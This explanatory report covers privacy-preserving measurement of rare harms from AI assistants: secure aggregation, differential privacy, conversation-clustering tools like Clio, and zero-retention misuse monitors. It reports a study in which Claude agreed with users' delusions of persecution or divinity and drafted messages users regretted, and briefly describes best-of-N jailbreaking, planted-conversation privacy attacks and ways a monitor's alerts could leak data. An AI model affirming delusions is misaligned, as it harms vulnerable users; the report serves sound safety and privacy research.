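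Real systems wrap at a prime number larger than any possible total. Since the servers can't see the answers, a hacked phone could submit shares of 5,000 instead of 1 and ruin the count. Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, prevents this by requiring a proof that each answer is valid. When numbers wrap at a prime, only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the phone sends each server a share of a short proof that its answer *x* satisfies *x*² = *x*. The servers check the proof together and discard any answer that fails, without learning *x*. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a current version called Prio3.

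*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) sets out how phones and servers should exchange these messages. The protocol, DAP, is a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, now in its twentieth revision. A phone encrypts one share for each of the two servers and uploads both to the "Leader", which forwards the other server's share to it, the "Helper". The servers check the proofs, use each upload at most once and release a total only when a batch contains an agreed minimum number of uploads.

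Even in a large batch, someone who controls all the other devices can subtract their known answers from the total and work out the remaining user's answer. The servers can prevent this by adding noise to their totals. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add its own noise, so that users stay protected even if one server is dishonest. If both servers add the full amount of noise for ε = 1, the standard error rises from 1.4 to about 2, and the 100 cases are still easy to detect.

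Every phone should upload a count every month, even if the count is 0. If only harmed users' phones sent uploads, the IP address on an upload would reveal that its user had been harmed, even though the count itself is encrypted. Including the zeros also provides the denominator for a rate of harm, the total number of phones reporting, which voluntary reports lack.

The proofs show that an answer is valid, but not that it is true. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. A prankster can't claim to be 4 metres tall, but can submit any number of false heights within the range. When a harm is rare, even a few fake reports can greatly distort the count. For the imaginary assistant, 100 fake accounts that each send a 1 would double it. Requiring users to log in makes this harder, but also makes them somewhat less anonymous.

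The answers stay private as long as one server is honest, but the total is only reliable if both are. If the AI company ran one of the servers, it could subtract 50 from its own column before the totals were combined, and no validity proof would expose the change. A company has more reason to falsify a count of injuries than a count of emoji. A regulator that relied on these counts would want the company to run neither server, and would also want to inspect the program on the phones.

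### Hiding an answer in a crowd

The shuffle model uses a different intermediary, a shuffler, which receives encrypted messages from phones, removes the senders' addresses, and passes the messages on in random order. The developer can count the "yes" messages but can't see where any of them came from.

With this anonymity, each phone can add far less noise. Suppose that every harmed user's phone sends a truthful "yes", and that every phone also has a 9 in 1 million chance of sending a fake one. About 90 fakes then arrive alongside the 100 real cases. The number of fakes has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the developer can subtract 90 from the total to get a good estimate of the real cases. A standard probability bound shows that this gives ε = 1 with a δ of less than 1 in 10 billion. Randomised response without a shuffler needs 2.7 million false answers at the same ε.

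Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) come even closer to central accuracy in *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages*. They prove that if phones can only add to the count, the error must grow as δ shrinks. In their design, a few phones also send "plus one" and "minus one" messages at random. Some of these come in pairs, which cancel out in the total but keep the developer from learning much by counting only the pluses. The remaining noise is almost the same as a central collector would add, and the average phone sends barely more than one message.

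The shuffler is the weak point, because someone who read the messages before it mixed them would find that more than half of the "yes" messages were true. The protection also depends on other people's phones to supply the fake messages, so the developer needs to know that most of those phones run the program.

### Publishing the count every week

If the developer published the same monthly count 52 times, each time with fresh noise, anyone could average the results to get within about 0.2 of the true number. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons of everything published about the same person, and the sum is the privacy budget. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) describes the budget as a measure of how much a person's risk may increase because her data is included.

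Suppose the developer promises ε = 1 for a year and wants a new figure every week. Each release gets 1/52 of the privacy budget, so its noise is 52 times as large, with a standard error of about 74. The imaginary assistant harms about 23 users a week, so the weekly figures would be useless. Monthly releases would each have a standard error of 17, small enough to detect the month's 100 cases and make a doubling obvious.

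The developer can mostly avoid this problem by limiting the number of weeks in which each user's phone may send a 1. If the limit is one week a year and the phone must send 0 in all the others, each user can change only one of the 52 figures. All 52 releases together stay within ε = 1, with a standard error of 1.4 each. A limit of four weeks raises the standard error to 5.7, which is still low enough for 23 cases to be visible.

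Whether the limit distorts the count depends on the harm. A first episode of psychosis happens only once, so a limit of one loses nothing. But if an assistant spends months encouraging the same user every week to starve herself, the count includes only one of those incidents.

Limits need even more care when the developer counts conversations instead of people. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can set such limits automatically. For example, it estimates how many categories each upload contributes to and sets the limit near the 83rd percentile. This is a sensible balance between noise and lost data for measuring ordinary use, but when the goal is to detect harm, it could discard much of the evidence from the heaviest users, including people who talk to a chatbot through the night.

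### What companies already count this way

Several companies use these methods on a large scale. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines maintains *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* on his blog, which includes the parameters companies have published. The table shows some of the systems that collect data from people's devices.

| System | What it measures | Where the noise is added | ε |
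|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, keyboard suggestions | New words that many users type | On the device | 16 per user per day |
| Apple, Health app | Which types of health data people use | On the device | 2 per user per day |
| Microsoft Windows | Time spent in particular apps | On the device | 1.672 per user per 6 hours |
| Google's Gboard keyboard | New words | On the device, before aggregation | 10 for each word on its own; 0.32 after aggregation |
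| Apple and Google, Exposure Notification | Use of COVID-19 contact-tracing apps | On the device, before aggregation | 8 on its own; lower after aggregation |

The epsilons are hard to compare because they cover different things. Apple's allowance resets daily, so by simple addition a month of keyboard suggestions could reach 480. Gboard's figure applies to a single word, and a user may contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. Desfontaines also lists an Android feature for selecting text whose reported ε is "in the hundreds". Users would therefore learn very little if an assistant's developer said only that its harm counts were "differentially private".

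In Gboard, aggregation strengthens the privacy guarantee for the same data from an ε of 10 to 0.32. *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) supplied part of the theory behind such gains. Google's *Sharing our latest differential privacy milestones and advancements* describes a shuffler-based system that runs on three billion devices and helped engineers find out why certain smart-home devices were crashing in the Google Home app. Crashes are a good target because a device can detect them with certainty. Google has retired RAPPOR, which collected browsing information from Chrome with noise added on each device.

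A few systems now cover AI features. Apple polls users who share analytics to find popular requests for Genmoji, emoji that a model draws from a description. It asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple set the amount of noise so that a term can be detected only when hundreds of people use it, and promises not to discover rare or unique prompts. This protects users well, but it is also likely to miss prompts from people in unusual kinds of trouble, since those prompts are likely to be rare.

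*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes AI that runs on users' own hardware and reports the topics of their questions. The device assigns each question to one of *K* topics. It reports the true topic with probability *e*^ε / (*e*^ε + *K* − 1) and otherwise reports one of the others at random. With 100 topics and ε = 1, the device would report the true topic less than 3% of the time. With 10 million reports, the estimated count for a rare topic would have a standard error of about 18,500, six times as large as for a single yes-or-no question.

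Google's Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones, uses a system closer to what an assistant would need. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) describe it in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. If a phone's owner has opted in, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them to protected hardware, where Google's Gemma 3 model sorts each one by topic, such as reminders or business meetings. A second program counts the topics and adds noise at ε = 1, and only these noisy counts leave the hardware. The phone releases its data only to programs whose code appears in a public log, so outsiders can check what Google runs. The model is larger than a phone could comfortably run, and developers can change the question they ask it at any time. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest "is the user frustrated?", and a developer could similarly ask whether an assistant had affirmed a delusion.

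Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. A developer who wants to protect all of a user's data from a given week must ensure that the user's phone uploads only once that week. The paper also acknowledges that the hardware can leak information through side channels, such as a program's timing or pattern of memory use.

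In May 2026 Google announced a system that would leave less for an attacker to find. The system, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), combines protected hardware with encryption that lets the server add up messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the pieces needed to decrypt the noisy total. Each phone submits its data in a single message, whereas earlier versions of Google's secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages.

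The planned use is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone. Google wants to measure how well the detectors work without seeing the content that triggered them. This is the closest existing equivalent to counting harmful interactions on private devices, though the announcement doesn't give a value for ε or any results. SafetyCore also deals with content that a program can recognise on the screen, whereas harm from an assistant may appear only in the user's life.

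### Harms that are not on the list

To count a harm, someone first has to define it. A developer who had listed self-harm, violence and eating disorders in 2024 could have received accurate figures for all three every month without learning that other users were coming to believe their chatbot was sentient. An "other" category would not help much, because a rise in it doesn't show what happened. Once someone has described the new harm, the developer can add a question about it, and could also apply that question to old chats still stored on phones to get figures for earlier months.

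Google's system partly relaxes this requirement. Cheu and colleagues describe a version in which analysts don't have to list the categories beforehand. The language model writes a label for each upload, and the system publishes a label only if its noisy count passes a threshold. In an example from Google's slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026, the labels "reminder" and "business meeting" pass and "alien encounter" does not.

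The threshold is necessary because a label that only one person's conversation could produce would expose that person. With ε = 1 and a δ of 1 in 10 billion, the standard calculation gives a threshold of about 23 uploads. The imaginary assistant's 100 cases would pass if the model gave them all the same label, but might not if it split them among "spiritual awakening", "secret mission", "scientific breakthrough" and a few other labels. Lenz and McBride each recognised the damage from thalidomide after a few cases, too few to pass such a threshold.

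## Summaries of conversations written by language models

A language model can look for harms that nobody has listed yet. It writes a one-sentence summary of each conversation in a large sample, and software then groups similar summaries. If thousands of users began telling an assistant that it was sentient, their conversations could form their own group even if no analyst had thought of that category.

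These tools keep the text of conversations from analysts and the public, but not from the provider's systems, because some party has to process it. They can't reach chats that exist only on a user's laptop, and under zero data retention there is no archive to run them on. They could, however, run under confidential computing, as Google's system for Recorder transcripts does.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

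Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the best-documented tool of this kind in 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details. Anthropic calls each attribute that it extracts a facet.
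2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
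5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see each cluster's description and size, with the clusters arranged in a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones. Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. These results are two years old and come from earlier models. The accuracy test also covered only topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper did not validate the system on questions about Claude's behavior or a user's emotional state, which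 matter most for detecting harm.

The information in the clusters depends on the question asked in the first step. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues asked what task users wanted done, and one resulting cluster covered dreams, consciousness and altered states. That description fits both a philosophy student and someone losing touch with reality. Asking whether the assistant had challenged the user's beliefs would have separated the two more clearly.

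The discoveries that Tamkin and colleagues describe in detail concern misuse. Clio found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also grouped sexual role-play from many accounts that had used the same elaborate prompt. Both were easy to spot because many accounts behaved alike. Harm to users may be harder to spot, because the people affected may be few and have little in common.

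The published research also leaves out business customers, including companies that build their own apps on Claude, so a companion app built on Claude would not appear in it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built similar tools. OpenAI's tool sorts conversations into labels that analysts wrote in advance, so it is better suited to counting known kinds of conversation than to discovering new ones.

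### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of harm with this method, covering 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It examines "disempowerment", which it defines as an assistant leaving a user with false beliefs, with judgments that don't reflect the user's own values, or with actions that go against those values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the study mainly rates each conversation's potential to disempower the user, which is a risk factor rather than a harm.

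A small model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest, from none to severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Claude also checked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
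|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

Clustering was the last step and covered only the flagged conversations. For beliefs about reality, 7,200 conversations formed 132 clusters. In one cluster, Claude told users they were right to think that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it agreed with users that they were prophets or gods. Usually the user proposed the false belief, Claude agreed, and the user built on the answer. Claude seldom invented the belief itself.

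One cluster describes about 50 cases in which users seemed to have acted on such beliefs, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In a similar number of cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and many regretted it immediately.

The researchers also discovered a classifier error by reading the descriptions of the clusters. The classifier was supposed to flag users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged some conversations in which users had made Claude call them "Master".

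Anthropic acknowledges that snapshots of conversations cannot directly confirm harm. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for distortions that occurred are probably too low, because people who come to regret a decision may never tell the assistant. But misclassification could make the figures too high. In their validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, so the model could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe, so if the model had rated one in ten truly moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total.

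If the imaginary assistant's 10 million users each had 20 conversations a month, they would have 200 million in total. At the rate for Claude, 152,000 of those would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The 100 users whom the assistant harms would have only 2,000 conversations. Even if the classifier flagged all 2,000, only 1 in 76 flagged conversations would come from a harmed user.

The study also treated every conversation separately, so it could not follow a delusion that grew over several weeks of chats.

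To look further back, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and the kinds of users who rate conversations may also have changed.

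Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-up than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values. A company that relied on the thumbs-down button to find harm would therefore tend to find these users but miss the ones who had acted on false beliefs.

### Outside researchers and their questions

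Anthropic staff chose the questions in the 2024 study and most likely in much of the work that followed. In 2026 the company let three outside groups choose their own questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied the programming tool Claude Code.

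Stanford found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work with serious consequences, such as answering legal or financial questions. Oxford's early results link users' moods to Claude's behavior. For example, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. None of the three focused on harm to users.

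Anthropic says that it had no say over the conclusions and that its contracts let it review the work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that could help people break its rules. But Anthropic drew the samples and ran the tool, and its staff read every cluster before the partners did. They altered or withheld 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. These clusters represented between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. When clusters described misuse, staff withheld only those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They told the partners the reason for each change, and Anthropic has since published the data in the form the partners received.

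Staff also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are a more serious problem than the redactions, and Anthropic admits that they are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its own researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks. The partners could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data.

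These errors are especially likely when researchers ask about harm. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault in every one, however small. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged, as Sharma and colleagues did. The instructions for writing descriptions also favor clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, so a description may call ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy".

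Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the tool puts each conversation in only one, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends classifiers for measuring how common a behavior is, and clusters for finding out what it looks like.

### Whether the summaries can expose a user

Anthropic gave the pilot's results to privacy researchers at Imperial College London before publishing them. The researchers spent two weeks trying to identify users, with $1,000 in Claude credits and a document defining what would count as a breach. They identified nobody. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't consider that a breach, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

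Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, one who plants chats in the data and then reads the summaries. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat plus invented medical chats. The attacker tried to learn one patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knew which models the system used and the minimum cluster size.

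With Alibaba's Qwen models in the pipeline, the attacker named a disease for 65 of 100 patients and was wrong once. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for 17 and was always right. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom was right for 22 of the 100, but nothing distinguished its correct guesses from its wrong ones. It guessed correctly for 4 of the 17 patients whose diseases leaked from the Claude version.

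The attack became much weaker as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it worked for about 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The diseases it identified were still always correct. When Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, it flagged none. It gave more than half of them the best possible rating, partly because they contained no names.

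Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack. In its document for the audit, the company describes planting conversations as possible, but far too difficult for the likely reward. It reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant the conversations or what the study's research question was. The conversations would also have to turn up in a random sample, form a tight cluster and get past human reviewers.

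Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people who know them, would have learned the study's design. They also point to reports that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of conversations, and argue that an audit should assume an attacker stronger than the most likely one. The Imperial audit can't settle this disagreement because its hypothetical attacker used only what Anthropic publishes.

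Random sampling offers a protection that the experiment left out, because Annamalai and colleagues always included the patient's chat in the data. If a study samples 250,000 of the imaginary assistant's 200 million monthly conversations, any particular chat has a 1 in 800 chance of being included. That seems a good reason not to worry much about the pilot. Sampling would give less protection in a search for rare harms, which would have to cover far more of the traffic.

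Accidental leaks are easier to prevent. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in 3,000 artificial chats. When the summaries quoted the chats, they leaked planted details from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Clio avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it describes conversations instead of quoting them. *CanaryBench* then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and added a filter that masked anything resembling contact details. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The perfect result is not surprising, because the filter included patterns that matched the planted details. It would not have recognised a person described in words.

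### A formal guarantee and its price

Clio's protections depend on how well language models follow instructions. Urania, the system by Liu and colleagues, instead relies on the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

Urania computes embeddings much as Clio does, but adds noise when it calculates the center of each cluster. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the summary. The second model isn't given the conversations, so it can't repeat what a user wrote.

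Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chats and measured how many of the topics from a simplified version of Clio it captured. In the table, ε is the sum of the amounts they assigned to the separate steps. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 | Not given |
| About 17 | 0.723 | About 3,700 |
| About 14 | 0.461 | About 3,300 |
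| About 8 | 0.271 | Not given |
| About 5 | 0.078 | About 300 |

When ε was lowered from 17 to 14, Urania lost only a tenth of its clusters but more than a third of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. Unusual conversations are the most likely to be left out, since a small group has little influence on where a noisy cluster center ends up. The summary also can't describe a new harm if none of the 200 words in the keyword list fits it, however many conversations contain it.

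The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than people, so someone who talks to an assistant every night for a month gets much weaker protection than the table suggests. An investigator of delusions would most want to study such heavy users.

Still, the noise makes attacks less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, which is looser than any setting in the table. With Claude models, only 48% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was again 100%.

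### Rare harms and the minimum cluster size

Anthropic requires each cluster to have a minimum number of users or conversations so that it doesn't expose a topic that only a few people discussed. This rule also hides rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

The imaginary assistant harms 1 in 100,000 users a month. If those users have as many conversations as everyone else, 1 in 100,000 conversations comes from one of them. The table assumes the 2024 cost of a run and a minimum of 50 conversations from 50 accounts, similar to Annamalai and colleagues' example.

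| Conversations analysed | Expected number from harmed users | Could they form a cluster? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000, as in each pilot study | 2 or 3 | No | $122 |
| 1.5 million, as in the disempowerment study | 15 | No | $732 |
| 200 million, the whole month | 2,000, from 100 accounts | Yes, if enough of them end up together | About $98,000 |

For a sample of 250,000 to contain 50 such conversations on average, the harm would have to affect 1 user in 5,000, or 2,000 people a month. Even if harmed users talked to the assistant ten times as much as others, the sample would contain only about 25 of their conversations, which is still too few. Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum would make the tool safer for users, but a harm would have to be even more common to be detected.

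In the pilot, Anthropic merged some clusters that were too small to publish. Two or three chats about a secret mission might therefore end up in a cluster called "personal and spiritual questions", where no reader would notice them.

A large provider could afford to analyse the whole month, but someone would have to read through the output to find the harm. If the clusters averaged 2,000 conversations, there would be 100,000 of them. Running a classifier first reduces the work. The 152,000 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs would make about 2,800 clusters of the size that Sharma and colleagues had, which a small team could read. But the team would have to suspect distorted beliefs before it could build that classifier, so it would lose some of the tool's ability to find unexpected harms. A broader filter, such as one that removes only technical work, would keep more of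 the unexpected cases but leave far more to read.

Anthropic's other solution is to turn off the size limits when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. It also turns off the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. They can therefore find a pattern involving only five people, which the researchers at Stanford or Oxford could not. A regulator looking for such cases would need similar access to users' accounts, or would have to rely on the company to report them.

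## Automated monitoring of conversations that staff cannot read

A language model can also read every conversation as it happens and send an alert when one matches a description, such as "the assistant agrees with a user's delusion". No person has to see the text, so a provider could run this monitor even on conversations it has promised not to keep. An alert can also be about a single account, whereas published summaries leave out anything that only a few people discussed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such monitors for their business customers, mainly to catch hackers.

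### The dispute over 30 days of logs

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a program can check each request as it passes through, but cannot compare it with earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools could detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

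Anthropic's first solution was to restrict ZDR. Since June 9, 2026, business customers who want its most capable models have had to let it keep their prompts and the replies for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It targets attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

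Automated systems check the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled procedure, for example after the software has flagged it. A log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers businesses models from several developers, Amazon stores the text and its own staff may review flagged traffic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

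The rule was unpopular. InfoQ (2026) reports that Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, accused Amazon of breaking the core value proposition of Bedrock. Anthropic had expected complaints and acknowledged in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. The text of a customer's interactions stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems read related interactions together. When they find a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert, investigates it in its own records and can choose to send OpenAI the text, for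 instance to appeal. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

Two weeks later Anthropic offered its customers a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. It reports its findings to the customer in a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies (Pogorelec 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's staff then look up the conversations.

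| | 30-day retention (June) | Private Safety Processing (August) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Anthropic's servers or the cloud company's | The customer's servers or OpenAI's | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can hold their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
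| What the monitor reads | Up to 30 days of prompts and replies | Related prompts and replies | A rolling window of prompts and replies |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged text, through a controlled procedure | The alert's category and severity | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved staff at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |

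Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS was in public beta by November 24. Pogorelec lists Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms as supported, with Microsoft's to follow. Amazon runs the monitor on Bedrock, and Google runs it in the deployments it manages. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use zero data retention (ZDR) with the newest generally available models during the transition, but Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement. On Bedrock, the arrangement ends on December 31, 2026.

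OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as a setting, but the company does not seem to have published the white paper by early December. OpenAI's staff have no copies of the customer's keys, but the monitor has to decrypt conversations to read them. Without the white paper, outsiders can't tell what would stop an employee from changing the monitor so that it copied the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that nobody outside the company could check this part of the promise before the paper came out.

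### Harms these systems are not looking for

Neither company's announcement mentions psychological harm. The people in the reported cases of delusion and suicide mostly used consumer apps, and Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

This gap matters less for now because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their consumers' chats and can monitor them without any special technology. The gap will grow if OpenAI carries out its plan to encrypt ChatGPT conversations with keys on users' devices. It already exists for apps that other businesses build on these models under ZDR. A companion app's developer using EFS might learn that someone was using the app to write malware, but would get no alert if the app encouraged a user to stop eating.

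Companies could add a category for delusions or self-harm, but they would have to decide who receives the alerts. Investigating a stolen password is part of a bank security team's job, but if the team learned that an employee had told the bank's assistant about suicidal thoughts, the bank would have medical information it could use against the employee. A consumer app has no security team, so its alerts would have to go to the provider, the user or someone the user had named beforehand.

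A month of text may also be too short. The man Østergaard described became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, so a 30-day window would never have covered the whole development. A monitor could instead store a score for each week and discard the conversations, but it would then hold a psychiatric record of every user.

### Running a monitor in protected hardware

Confidential computing could provide some of the missing proof that staff can't read the text. The announcements of Private Safety Processing and EFS don't mention confidential computing. But in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy infrastructure team at OpenAI, discusses it as a basis for safety checks on cloud AI.

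A monitor could work like this:

1. A processor loads the monitoring program into protected memory, which it encrypts.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program, a code that would reveal any change to it. It signs the hash with a secret key that depends on the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and looks for the hash on a public list of approved programs. This is the attestation.
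4. If both checks succeed, the computer releases the key to the stored conversations in a form that only the approved program can use.
5. The program reads the conversations and sends out alerts in a fixed format, for example one of 20 categories and a severity from 1 to 4.

The fixed format keeps the program from putting a user's words into an alert, because 20 categories and four levels allow only 80 different alerts. A long series of alerts could still encode a message, which is one reason to limit how many the program may send about each account.

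Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone with its secret keys could produce a valid signature for a fake machine. They would also have to trust whoever has physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys, including some used for attestation, from computers with Intel and AMD protections. The attacker had to connect a device to the server's memory. Intel and AMD do not design these protections to resist physical attacks, and the company that runs a data centre has the physical access needed to carry one out.

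Attestation confirms which program is running but not how well it works. If the monitor is a language model, inspectors can confirm that the same model runs every day, but they can't work out from its billions of parameters which conversations it will flag, so they would have to test it with sample conversations. A company that can add programs to the approved list without outside review can also replace a careful monitor with an intrusive one through an update. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges. Appeals are hard because a user who disputes an alert may have to reveal the conversation that the system was keeping private.

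### Why most alerts about rare harms are wrong

Even a monitor that leaked no private information would produce mostly false alarms when checking for a rare harm. Its accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of harmed users it flags) and specificity (the share of unharmed users it does not flag).

Suppose that a detector checks all 10 million users of the imaginary assistant each month, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity:

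| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct (90 of 10,090), even though the detector wrongly flags only one unharmed user in a thousand. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 90 unharmed users, which would require a specificity of 99.9991%.

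These numbers are optimistic. A sensitivity of 90% is possible only if nearly all harmed users leave traces in their chats, but some never tell the assistant what happened to them. The 99.9% specificity also applies to a whole month of each user's conversations. If the detector had the same specificity for each conversation, and each user had 20 a month, it would flag about 2% of unharmed users, or about 198,000 people, at least once.

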